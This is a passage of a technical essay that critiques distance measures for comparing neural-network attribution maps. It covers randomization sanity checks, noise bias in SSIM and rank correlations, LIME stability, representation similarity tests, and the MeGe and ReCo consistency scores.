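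*Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) reports a similar pattern for SHAP scores of networks trained on several kinds of molecular data. Adding meaningless features lowered the rank correlation with the original scores, though the molecules tended to keep their general place in the ranking. The paper suggests that noise may shuffle molecules among nearby ranks. But this does not explain all of the decline, because even the top molecules of one data type drifted to lower ranks relative to those of another.

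### Randomized networks and the advantage of noise

Noise has influenced practice most through the randomization check on explainers, in which a large distance counts as a success. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomize the network one layer or block at a time, starting from the output, and measure the change in the attribution mainly with SSIM and with the Spearman correlation on both signed and absolute scores.

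The choice among these measures can reverse the conclusion about whether an explanation depends on the model's weights. When the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, were randomized in 17 stages, SSIM and the Spearman correlation of absolute scores stayed high for Integrated Gradients. The Spearman correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, because the new weights scrambled the signs.

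Later studies found that rank correlations fall especially quickly when a network's weights are randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also tested Integrated Gradients on an Inception model. The Spearman correlation was close to zero once the last layer was random and stayed there until the whole network was random, so it could not distinguish slight damage from total damage. The same study suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, added noise causes part of the drop. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) computed absolute rank and Pearson correlations on the same maps of an image classifier called HiT. When the classification layer was randomized, the rank correlation fell more steeply than the Pearson correlation.

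Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that such tests favour noisy explainers. Let A and B be the attributions before and after randomization, with fixed means. Assume that their expected covariance σ_AB is not negative, so the two maps do not systematically oppose each other. The absolute value of SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero. The proof takes only a few lines:

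1. SSIM is a product of two factors. The first depends only on the means and never exceeds 1 in absolute value.
2. The second factor is (2σ_AB + c₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂), which rises with the covariance and is therefore smallest at σ_AB = 0.
3. At that point, SSIM is at most c₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂).

An explainer that returns independent random scores has zero covariance, so it gets the best possible result without using the model at all.

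The last formula also shows how strongly SSIM's constants can inflate the similarity of unrelated maps. With c₂ = 0.0009, two unrelated patches with equal means have an SSIM of 0.04 if each has a variance of 0.01, but 0.82 if each has a variance of 0.0001 (author's arithmetic). This may be one reason SSIM stayed high for Integrated Gradients, whose maps contain large areas with scores near zero.

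Binder and colleagues prove the same for the Spearman correlation, assuming that the ranks have non-negative covariance. They wrongly add that this holds exactly when the scores have non-negative covariance. The scores (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100) and (2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1) have a negative covariance, but their ranks have a positive one. This error does not affect the theorem. For 1 − |ρ|, the theorem does not need the covariance assumption, because an absolute correlation cannot be negative.

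A third theorem concerns mean squared error after each map has been divided by the square root of its average squared score. The expected error is

2 − 2·E[AB] / √(E[A²]·E[B²]),

which is twice the cosine distance. Under the same assumption it is again largest for uncorrelated maps, and it is close to 2 if the average scores are close to zero. In the experiments, the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2, which Binder and colleagues take as a possible sign of shattered gradients.

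Noise can make two networks' attribution maps look much less alike than their underlying signals are. Suppose each map is a signal plus independent noise, and let q be the share of its variance that comes from the signal. If the two signals have a Pearson correlation of r, the maps have a correlation of q·r. With r = 0.6, the maps' correlation is 0.57 for an explainer with q = 0.95 but 0.18 for one with q = 0.3. The noisier explainer therefore looks more responsive to the model in the randomization check, and it makes two trained networks appear to rely on different evidence when they are compared.

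Binder and colleagues also compare the randomization check with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three network architectures. They blur the 30 regions with the highest average scores and record how far the prediction drops. Guided backpropagation does worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the randomization check, but clearly outperforms all three in the occlusion test. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, also clearly outperform those three in the occlusion test. This reversal is weaker evidence than the theorems because, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, occlusion produces unrealistic images and its results depend on how the regions are altered.

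Another problem with this check is that the correct distance is often below the maximum. In a ResNet, skip connections carry signals past the randomized layers. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated significantly with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed. Networks without skip connections also retain some structure, because strongly activated features tend to dominate regardless of the random weights that follow. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one (calculated here from their bound). A maximum distance between the maps therefore probably overstates the change.

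Binder and colleagues conclude that the check can show whether randomization affects an explainer at all, but should not be used to rank the explainers that pass. This seems right, and it also applies to model comparison. Greater distances with gradients than with Grad-CAM do not show that gradients reveal more about the models.

### Removing the noise, or abandoning the distance

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) redesign the check in two ways. The smooth version keeps the same distance but first reduces noise in the maps by averaging attributions over 50 noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. It then compares the original network's maps with the randomized network's. Using more than 50 copies changed the results little.

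Smoothing had the effect the theorems predict. SSIM between explanations from before and after randomization rose strongly for gradient methods, making them look less responsive, but hardly changed for guided backpropagation and one LRP variant. However, the largest gap between explainers shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

That is a small reduction. If the noise were independent across copies, averaging 50 attributions would raise a signal share of 0.3 to about 0.96 (author's arithmetic). Either much of the noise remains after averaging, perhaps because the copies are too similar, or most of the gap has another cause. The results therefore support the claim that noise biases the comparison, but not that it accounts for most of the gap.

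Smoothing also changes what the researcher is measuring, because an average over noisy copies describes the model's behaviour around the input, not at it. Hedström and colleagues point out that noisiness is arguably a property of the explainer, so removing it may give a misleading picture of what users will see. This objection is weaker when comparing models, since the question is about the models rather than the explainer. The researcher still needs to apply the same smoothing to both models and report its strength.

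The efficient version abandons pairwise distances. It sorts the scores of each map into a histogram, computes the histogram's entropy ξ, and reports the relative rise after complete randomization:

(ξ(after) − ξ(before)) / ξ(before).

The reasoning is that a random network has nothing informative to explain, so its attributions should look more random than a trained network's. An explainer that returns pure noise has high entropy for both networks, so its entropy does not increase. Random attributions scored consistently lower on this measure than on the original check, although in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored even lower than random attributions. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient methods. In Hedström and colleagues' reliability tests, one of the two new versions came first in all 16 settings, often by less than the margin of error.

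The entropy of a histogram ignores where the scores are. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that scrambling the pixels of a map turns its structure into salt-and-pepper noise but leaves this entropy unchanged. It recommends measures based on differences between neighbouring pixels. Similarly, if randomization moved all the importance from the panda to the background without changing the set of scores, the redesigned check would give zero. Entropy can therefore help to judge an explainer, but it cannot replace a distance between the attributions of two models.

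### What unrelated maps score

A distance of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing the distance between two unrelated maps. The distance between unrelated maps depends on the formula, the preprocessing and the smoothness of the maps.

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, raise the issue of noise when they compare ordinary networks for chest X-rays with differentially private ones. Private training adds noise to each update so that the network reveals little about any single patient. Manna and Sett reject the cosine because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and the ℓp norms because they require normalization. They count how often the signs of two attributions disagree, discard cases above 15 per cent, and compute Kendall's τ on the positive pixels of the rest.

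The near-orthogonality of unrelated high-dimensional vectors is a weak reason to prefer Kendall's τ to cosine, because τ has the same property. For two unrelated signed maps of 50,176 pixels, the cosine typically lies within 0.005 of zero and τ within 0.003 (author's arithmetic). This concentration around zero is useful because it makes the value for unrelated maps predictable, but it also makes small positive values hard to judge. In so many dimensions, a cosine of 0.03 is far above chance, yet it may be too small to matter.

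The cosine has a greater problem when the scores are non-negative. If the scores in two unrelated maps are absolute values of Gaussian noise, the cosine between the maps is 2/π, or 0.64. A cosine of 0.70 is then only a sixth of the way from unrelated to identical maps. The Pearson correlation between the two unrelated maps is about zero.

In Manna and Sett's results for Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, the signs disagreed in more than 45 per cent of cases, close to the 50 per cent expected from random signs. Saliency maps passed the sign check automatically because they contain no negative scores. For the explainers that passed, the average τ never exceeded 0.32, which Manna and Sett regard as very poor agreement. But a τ of 0.32 would also result if two maps agreed fully on the top 18 per cent of the pixels compared and ordered the rest at random. The low τ is therefore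 good evidence that private training changes the overall ranking, but weaker evidence that it changes which regions matter most.

The distance 1 − |ρ| between unrelated maps depends on how smooth the maps are. It is close to 1 for gradient maps, which have many independent pixels. A smooth map may contain only about ten independent values, however many pixels it has. The absolute correlation between two unrelated maps of this kind averages 0.27 by chance, so they are about 0.73 apart (author's arithmetic). A researcher who compares these distances directly would conclude that networks agree more under the smooth explainer than under the gradient explainer, even if they agree under neither.

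Fel and colleagues' MeGe score is 1/(1 + average distance). The distance they describe, 1 − |ρ|, is at most 1, so the score cannot fall below 0.5. Yet they report 0.40 for saliency maps and 0.36 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet. These scores imply average distances of 1.5 and 1.8, so the computation must have differed from the description.

The Wasserstein distance has the opposite bias to the correlations. Noise spreads importance evenly, so very little of it has to move far to turn one noisy map into another. On a strip of 100 pixels, two maps of independent random scores between 0 and 1 are only about 2.6 places apart, while two maps that each mark one random pixel are 33 places apart on average (author's arithmetic). Noise also shrinks the distance between maps that really differ. If a share w of the importance in both maps is an even background, the distance is 1 − w times what it would be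 without the background. At w = 0.8, the distance between the maps of two networks that rely on opposite ends of the image is a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

A noisier explainer can make the same two networks look further apart on a rank correlation and closer together on the Wasserstein distance. Reporting the distance between unrelated maps next to each result would reveal both effects. Shuffling the pixels is a poor way to produce unrelated maps, because it destroys their smoothness. Attributions from the same networks for different images are better, though they may all favour the centre of the picture. The distance between repeated runs, or between attributions for slightly altered copies of the input, gives a reference value for maps that should nearly match.

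### Restricting or weighting the features

Smoothing is meant to remove the noise. A distance can also limit the influence of noisy features by excluding low scores or giving them less weight.

Top-k overlap excludes the low scores completely. It is 1 in the example with independent low scores, and in the table above it stays at its ideal value until σ exceeds 0.1. It also discards the scores within the top group, and it becomes unstable when many features have scores near the cutoff.

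Computing a rank correlation on only the top features keeps more information, but the selection can create a correlation. Suppose a researcher compares two unrelated maps on every pixel that is in the top 1 per cent of at least one of them. Nearly all these pixels are high in one map and low in the other, so their Spearman correlation is about −0.75. The distance 1 − |ρ| is then 0.25, and the unrelated maps appear to agree closely (author's arithmetic). The selection must therefore not depend on both maps in this way. *A Note about* proposes comparing only the pixels that differ from the baseline image, which avoids the problem because the input alone determines which pixels count. Selecting the top features of one map, then of the other, and averaging the two correlations also avoids it.

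The Pearson correlation and the cosine already weight features by magnitude, without a cutoff, because features with small scores contribute little to a sum of products. This is a further reason to prefer them to the Spearman correlation when many scores are near zero. However, they are sensitive to extreme scores. In two otherwise unrelated maps of 32 by 32 pixels, one pixel that is 32 standard deviations above the rest in both maps raises the Pearson correlation to 0.5. Top-k overlap would reveal this, because the maps would share that top pixel but few others beyond those expected by chance.

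## What passing a screening test shows, and stricter tests

All six candidate distances passed Fel and colleagues' moving-spot and growing-noise tests, so the tests gave no reason to prefer one over another. Fel and colleagues instead considered the computing time of the Wasserstein distance, the higher variance of SSIM and ℓ2 under noise, and the instability of the Dice score when the important region was small. They raised no objection to ℓ1, but chose 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the Spearman correlation, to stay in line with earlier work.

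Passing a screening test is at most a necessary condition for a good distance. Each test compares one series of artificial maps with the same starting map. A distance that falls as the spot moves away or as the noise grows lacks a property the researcher wanted, which is a reason to reject it. If the distance rises, its behaviour on all other pairs of maps is still unknown. Locality has no meaning in most tables, so a distance for them doesn't need to pass the spot test.

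The results don't rank the candidates either. A steeper curve is no better than a flatter one, because squaring a distance changes the steepness without changing which of two pairs is closer. Neither test compares attributions from two trained networks. The tests use a single spot with independent noise in each pixel, whereas real maps can have several important regions, negative scores and noise that is correlated between neighbouring pixels.

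Passing a screening test is stronger evidence for a distance if a bad distance would have failed. Fel and colleagues used random scores as a control for the explainers but describe no such control for the distances.

### A poor distance that passes both tests

Such a control is easy to build. Set negative scores to zero and divide each map by its sum, so that pixel i, at position xᵢ, has a share Pᵢ of the importance. Then keep only the centre of mass m and the spread s:

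m = Σ Pᵢxᵢ

s = √( Σ Pᵢ‖xᵢ − m‖² )

d(φ, ψ) = ‖m_φ − m_ψ‖ + |s_φ − s_ψ|

When a 4 by 4 pixel spot moves along the upper edge of a 32 by 32 image, its spread stays the same and its centre moves by the same number of pixels as the spot. The distance equals that number, from 0 to 28. It therefore satisfies even the strict version of locality, which ℓ1 and 1 − |ρ| do not.

The distance also grows with noise, because noise distributes importance more evenly over the image, which moves the centre of mass towards the middle and increases the spread. For a spot in the corner with a score of 1 on a background of 0, the distance from the clean map is about 12.5 with noise of σ = 0.01, 27 at σ = 0.1 and 31 at σ = 1 (author's arithmetic).

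Yet this distance can be 0 between maps that have no marked pixel in common. On a grid of 3 by 3 pixels, suppose one map marks the pixels to the left and right of the middle, and another marks the pixels above and below it. Both maps have their centre of mass in the middle and a spread of 1, so the distance between them is 0. Their cosine distance is 1, the maximum for maps without negative scores. Similarly, in a photograph, one network might rely on two bamboo stems at the left and right edges while the other relies on the panda's ears and paws, and the distance could still be 0.

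This distance is a pseudometric, so the triangle inequality doesn't exclude it. An extra test, such as rotating two spots around their common centre, would exclude it, but someone could then construct a distance that passes all three tests and fails elsewhere. Stricter tests need real explanations, or models with known differences.

### How the measure changes the apparent stability of LIME

Burger and colleagues used a real explainer, LIME, to explain a text classifier's predictions on tweets, which averaged 11 words, and descriptions of medical symptoms, which averaged 29. They attacked the texts by replacing words with close neighbours in meaning, keeping the predicted class the same and choosing the replacements that changed the explanation most. An attack succeeded when the similarity between the old and new explanations fell below a threshold. With nine similarity measures, four thresholds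 and 50 attacks for each combination, they generated 1,800 attacked texts per dataset.

The same explainer looked very stable or very unstable depending on the measure. At a threshold of 50 per cent on the symptom texts, the attack succeeded in 2 per cent of cases under a Jaccard measure that weights words by their LIME scores, and in 98 per cent under the plain Jaccard measure.

In a follow-up, *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025), Burger, Walter and colleagues changed the measures so that replacing "vomit" with "puked" counts as a smaller change than replacing it with an unrelated word. They estimated how synonymous two words are from the cosine between their word embeddings, which are vectors learned from the contexts words appear in. The table gives success rates on the symptom texts at the 50 per cent threshold.

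| Measure | Plain | With synonym weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall, as they define it (mismatched positions) | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Jaccard | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.92 | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0 |

Burger and colleagues conclude that the plain Jaccard and footrule measures are far too sensitive and that rank-biased overlap is a strong candidate. Their figures show that a claim about LIME's stability means little unless the measure is named. The figures are weaker evidence about which measure is best, because a similarity of 50 per cent reflects a different amount of change under each measure; Jaccard similarity, for example, falls to 50 per cent when a third of the words change.

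Rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5 depends almost entirely on the top word. The similarity is at least about 0.69 if that word keeps its place, even if every other word in a long list changes, and at most 0.5 if it doesn't (author's arithmetic). Because no values fall between these bounds, thresholds of 50 and 60 per cent should give the same success rate, and both give 0.24 on the symptom texts and 0.40 on the tweets. These rates are the share of attacks that displaced the most important word.

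The synonym weighting also has faults. The weighted Jaccard measure counts both the original word and its replacement in the denominator, so replacing every word with a perfect synonym gives a similarity of 0.5 instead of 1. The weighted footrule divides the number of places a replacement has moved by its synonymy with the original word. A replacement that stays in the same place therefore adds nothing to the distance, however unrelated it is, unless the synonymy is exactly zero. This may explain much of the fall from 0.92 to 0. Burger and colleagues also applied the weighted measures to attacks that had targeted the plain ones, and attacks aimed at the weighted measures might succeed more often.

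Some of the instability is real. In one tweet about dogs and tennis, replacing "play" with "toy" raised the LIME score of "tennis" from 0.04 to 3.04 and moved it from seventh place to first. A fairer comparison of measures would set a separate threshold for each, based on how much LIME's explanations vary between runs on the unchanged text. An attack would then count as successful only if it changed the explanation more than, say, 95 per cent of the repeated runs did. Burger and colleagues note that this variation alone lowers similarity to around 70 per cent on some datasets.

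### Checks on real heat maps

For images, Al-Ghetaa (2024), in *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Explainability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, proposes a test based on a simple expectation. Two explainers applied to the same photograph should produce closer maps than the same explainers applied to different photographs. For explainers A and B, the "sharpness" of a distance is the share of photographs i for which

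d(Aᵢ, Bᵢ) < average of d(Aᵢ, Bⱼ) over all other photographs j.

The thesis applies this to 200 photographs, ten explainers and one network. It compares ℓ1, ℓ2, SSIM, two other pixel-based measures and LPIPS, which measures how differently a trained network responds to two images.

Distances between the raw maps did poorly, even when the maps seemed to highlight the same areas. Al-Ghetaa attributes this to differences in numerical scale and to the small scores that gradient methods give to unimportant pixels. Rescaling the maps and comparing masked photographs raised sharpness markedly. A masked photograph keeps the original pixels where an explainer's scores are high and removes the rest.

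Part of that rise probably comes from the photographs rather than the explanations. Suppose both explainers return random scores, each mask keeps half the pixels, and removed pixels become black. If a pixel has brightness a in one photograph and b in another, its expected ℓ1 difference is a/2 between two masked copies of the first photograph, and half the larger of a and b between masked copies of the two different photographs (author's arithmetic). Copies of the same photograph are therefore closer on average, and random explanations would have a sharpness close to 1. Comparing the masks themselves, with 1 for a kept pixel and 0 for a removed one, would avoid this, and random explanations would score about 0.5.

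*How Can One Choose the Best CAM-Based Explainability Method* (Costa, Moura and Alvim, 2026) tests distances against human perception. Fifty people drew boxes around the dog in 17 photographs of Chihuahuas, and the researchers combined the boxes into one heat map per photograph. For each of twelve distances, they ranked nine explainers of the Grad-CAM family by how far their maps were from the human one. Another fifty people voted for the map they thought best explained the most important parts of the dog. A distance does well if its ranking resembles the ranking by votes.

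Manhattan (ℓ1) distance and correlation distance (one minus the Pearson correlation) came closest to the human ranking most often, on 6 of the 17 photographs each, but their lead was slim. With the setting that spreads weight more evenly over the top places, the Wasserstein distance came closest on 5. With all places weighted equally, cosine led with 6. The twelve distances produce at most ten different rankings, because squared Euclidean distance gives the same ranking as Euclidean distance, and for maps without negative scores the weighted Jaccard distance is an increasing function of the Bray–Curtis distance.

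Vote splitting may also have distorted the human ranking used to judge the distances. Grad-CAM and a variant called XGrad-CAM received identical scores on every distance for every photograph, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a software error may be the cause. If the maps were identical too, people who preferred them had to split their votes. Grad-CAM came last with 54 of 850 votes and XGrad-CAM received 55, but together they would have come fourth.

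The whole approach is also open to the objection that people can judge whether a heat map is plausible, but not whether it reflects the model's reasoning. If a network recognizes Chihuahuas by the sofas they lie on, an accurate map highlights the sofa, but people would prefer an inaccurate map that highlights the dog. Fel and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias, in which explanations look useful to people but don't reflect the model's behaviour. The objection applies fully to the Chihuahua study, because its participants answered a question about the dog.

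The objection applies much less if people judge only how similar two maps are. A distance is computed from the two maps alone, so people can judge the same maps without seeing the photograph or the prediction. If most of them find map A closer to B than to C, a distance meant to predict what users notice should also put A closer to B. However, the colour scale of a heat map affects what people notice, and a difference too faint to see may still matter for how the network works. Human judgements of similarity are therefore a reasonable standard for explanations shown to users, but a poor one for finding out whether two networks work in the same way.

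### Grounding a distance in what models do

Researchers who compare layers of neural networks face the same choice among distances. They represent each layer by its neurons' activations on a fixed set of inputs and measure the distance between two such representations. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, require a good distance to be sensitive to changes that alter what a network can do (sensitivity) and insensitive to changes that do not (specificity).

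Their main candidates are the Procrustes distance, CKA (centred kernel alignment) and PWCCA (a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis). The Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. CKA compares the similarities between inputs in one representation with those in the other. PWCCA averages the correlations between the best-matching directions of the two representations.

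In a first trial on the language model BERT, CKA and PWCCA showed opposite weaknesses. Ding and colleagues removed the components of the last layer one by one, starting with those along which activations vary least. They counted the change as detected once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two networks trained from different random starting points. CKA did not detect the change until 97 per cent of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the representation had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. PWCCA detected the change when about 55 per cent were gone and accuracy was 75 per cent. But it also gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two networks with different starting points than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

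They then turned the idea into a general procedure:

1. Collect representations that differ in known ways, such as layer, random start or number of deleted components.
2. Choose a reference A, normally the one with the highest accuracy.
3. For every other representation B, compute the distance d(A, B) and the difference in behaviour |f(A) − f(B)|, where f is a measure such as accuracy on some task.
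4. Report the rank correlation between the distances and the differences in behaviour.

The table gives the Spearman correlations for language models. The last three rows measure accuracy on unusual test sets. HANS contains sentence pairs that mislead a model that relies on shared words.

| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, layer | Accuracy of a simple classifier (question answering) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
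| Random start, deleted components | Accuracy of a simple classifier (sentiment) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The first three rows separate the candidates, unlike two tests that everything passes. CKA leads in one row and comes last in two, while Procrustes is always close to the best. The last two rows rank the distances hardly better than Fel and colleagues' tests do, but they reveal a limit that all three distances share. Even a good distance should have a correlation with f well below 1, because it has to reflect every important difference and f measures only one.

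Networks that differed only in the random start of fine-tuning ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent accuracy on HANS, and all three distances partly tracked these differences. A strong reaction to the random start is therefore not always a fault, although Ding and colleagues at first treated it as one. A test that requires small attribution distances between such networks could likewise reject a distance for detecting a real difference between them.

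Other researchers have since applied the procedure to measures that connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another (*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, 2024).

A test based on behaviour can also penalize a distance unfairly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that networks with very similar representations nearly always perform similarly, but that networks with quite different representations often do too. The same is likely true of attributions. If every panda in the data sits beside bamboo, a network that recognizes the panda and a network that recognizes the bamboo can give identical answers. A good distance should separate their explanations, but the procedure would count this as an error if f were accuracy on ordinary photographs. The networks' answers would differ if the bamboo were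 removed from the photographs.

### A comparable test for attributions

Ding and colleagues suggest extending such tests to explanations of predictions, for instance by using networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes them misclassify certain inputs. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark for representations, uses a similar idea that it calls grounding by design. Researchers build groups of models so that models are alike within each group and different between groups, and a good measure should recover the groups.

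For attributions, one could add a small square to the corner of some training photographs of one class. Networks trained with the square in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of those photographs should learn to rely on it to different degrees. The average drop in the class score when the square is removed from a test photograph measures that reliance without using an explainer. The test would then correlate differences in reliance with distances between attributions, both measured from a network trained without the square. Training several networks from different random starts at each percentage would show how much the distances vary when reliance is about the same.

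The choice of explainer would affect the result, because a distance cannot detect the square if the explainer misses it. Comparing many distances on the same maps helps to show whether the explainer or the distance caused a failure. If every distance fails, the explainer is probably the cause, but if top-k overlap succeeds and the Spearman correlation fails, the correlation is the cause.

That outcome is quite likely. A square of 16 by 16 pixels covers a share p of about 0.5 per cent of a 224 by 224 image. Suppose its pixels rise from the lowest ranks to the highest and all other pixels keep their order. The Spearman correlation with the original map is then

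ρ = 1 − 6p(1 − p),

or 0.97. The distance 1 − |ρ| is only 0.03, although the network has switched to entirely new evidence. With k equal to the number of pixels in the square, the overlap of the top pixels falls to zero, so the corresponding distance is 1 (author's arithmetic). Ordinary differences between random starts could easily exceed 0.03 and hide the square from the Spearman distance. Neither of the original screening tests would reveal this weakness.

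In 2023, Anna Hedström and colleagues proposed a related check, MetaQuantus, for scores of explanation quality, which should change little under minor perturbations and clearly under disruptive ones. A version for distances could use a second run of RISE on the same network as the minor perturbation, and a switch to a network that relies on the square as the disruptive one. It could then score a distance by the probability that two maps separated by a disruptive perturbation are further apart than two separated by a minor one, which is 0.5 for a useless distance and 1 for a perfect one. This probability doesn't depend on the distance's units, so it avoids the problem of shared thresholds in the LIME experiments.

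A distance also has to give consistent results across images. Fel and colleagues report that Richard Tomsett and colleagues tested measures of fidelity, meaning how well an explanation reflects the model, and found high variance, sensitivity to the baseline and low consistency. Distances could be checked similarly by splitting the test images in half and seeing whether the same pair of networks is closest in both halves. Suppose one pair is closer than another by 0.02 on average, but this difference varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.2. A 95 per cent chance of finding the correct order then requires about 270 images (author's arithmetic), so a comparison based on a few dozen could easily reverse it.

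## Comparing models by the distance between their explanations

Fel and colleagues use distances between attributions to judge a way of training networks together with an explainer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train five networks of the same architecture, each on four of five equal folds of the data, and check that they reach similar accuracy.
2. For every image x, take the network that did not see x in training and measure the distance from its attribution to that of each of the other four.
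3. Put the distance into a set S₌ if both networks classify x correctly, or into a set S≠ if only one does. Discard it if both are wrong.
4. Condense the two sets into two scores, MeGe (mean generalizability) and ReCo (relative consistency).

MeGe uses only S₌:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average of S₌)

It is 1 if the explanations of correct networks never differ, and it falls as they move apart. ReCo measures how well a single threshold γ separates the two sets:

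ReCo = max over γ of TPR(γ) + TNR(γ) − 1

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of distances in S₌ at or below the threshold γ, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of distances in S≠ above γ. Suppose S₌ contains the distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and S≠ contains 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The average of S₌ is 0.3, so MeGe is 0.77. A threshold of 0.3 puts three of the four distances in S₌ and all three in S≠ on the correct side, so ReCo is 0.75. Fel and colleagues also considered measuring how far apart the two distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the Wasserstein distance, but decided against it because these measures could give a good score even if the disagreeing networks had the more similar explanations.

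MeGe is hard to interpret without ReCo. An edge detector, for example, returns the same map of a photograph regardless of the network. All distances are then 0 and MeGe is 1, the best possible score, but ReCo is 0 because no threshold can separate the two sets. ReCo also depends less on the exact formula for the distance. It uses only the order of the distances, so it is the same for 1 − |ρ| and for its square root. MeGe changes under such a transformation, which can reverse the ranking of two explainers.

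### Results for damaged and 1-Lipschitz networks

The results date from 2020–2022 and come from ResNet-50 networks on 50 classes of ImageNet and ResNet-18 networks on three datasets of smaller images. Fel and colleagues also deliberately damaged networks and found that MeGe and ReCo fell. They repeated this check for a fidelity score, which is the correlation between the total attribution of a random 15 per cent of the image and the drop in the class score when those pixels are set to zero. On ImageNet the fidelity score hardly changed, even with strong damage. This is to be expected, since an explainer can describe a bad network faithfully. It also shows that MeGe and ReCo respond to something in the networks that fidelity does not measure.

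Fel and colleagues report 175 networks in this check, but one undamaged and six damaged conditions, each with five folds on four datasets, would make 140. They also describe the damage inconsistently. In the main text they add noise to 5, 10 and 30 per cent of the layers, but in the appendix they add it to every convolutional layer, with its intensity determining how many parameters it affects.

The table gives the scores on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps differently. The last column is for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than the input does.

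| Explainer | Fidelity, ResNet-18 | MeGe, ResNet-18 | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

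ReCo is higher for the 1-Lipschitz networks with every explainer except Grad-CAM++, where it falls by half. Fel and colleagues report the same pattern for MeGe and conclude that such networks give more consistent explanations. All the networks classify about 78 per cent of the images correctly, so accuracy does not explain the difference.

However, the two groups of networks differ in architecture as well as in the Lipschitz constraint. The 1-Lipschitz networks have only three convolutional layers and no skip connections, while a standard ResNet-18 has 17 convolutional layers along its main path. A small network may have more consistent explanations simply because it is small. Training the same three-layer network without the constraint would separate the two effects. Still, the constraint could explain why the four explainers that rely on the gradient at the input gain the most, between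 0.41 and 0.75, since it limits how large that gradient can be. Part of the gain may therefore come from less noisy gradients rather than from networks using more similar evidence.

### Reported scores that do not fit the formulas

A distance of at most 1 cannot produce the MeGe score of 0.36 that Fel and colleagues report for SmoothGrad on ImageNet. It also cannot produce SmoothGrad's identical score on Fashion-MNIST, or the scores below 0.5 for SmoothGrad and the saliency map in the table above.

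A forgotten absolute value probably doesn't explain these scores. The plain distance 1 − ρ can reach 2, but a MeGe score of 0.36 would then require an average correlation of −0.78 between correct networks. Fel and colleagues also state that every explainer did better than the control with random scores, so on ImageNet the control's MeGe must be below 0.36 and its average distance above 1.78. But unrelated random maps have a distance of about 1 with or without the absolute value. The scores must therefore come from a different distance or from additional scaling, which the paper does not describe. The order of the explainers may still be informative, but a reader can't convert a MeGe score back into an average Spearman correlation.

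The printed definition of ReCo has a different problem. It divides the number of distances from S₌ at or below γ by all distances at or below γ, which gives precision instead of the true positive rate. The printed TNR likewise divides by all distances above γ. In the small example above, using the printed formulas changes ReCo from 0.75 to 0.80 and moves the best threshold to 0.6.

The difference can be much larger. Fel and colleagues want ReCo to be independent of the networks' accuracy, but the printed version depends on the sizes of the two sets. Suppose S₌ has 900 distances and S≠ has 100, and a threshold puts 80 per cent of each on the correct side. The standard rates then give 0.60, while the printed ones give 0.28. With 500 distances in each set, both give 0.60.

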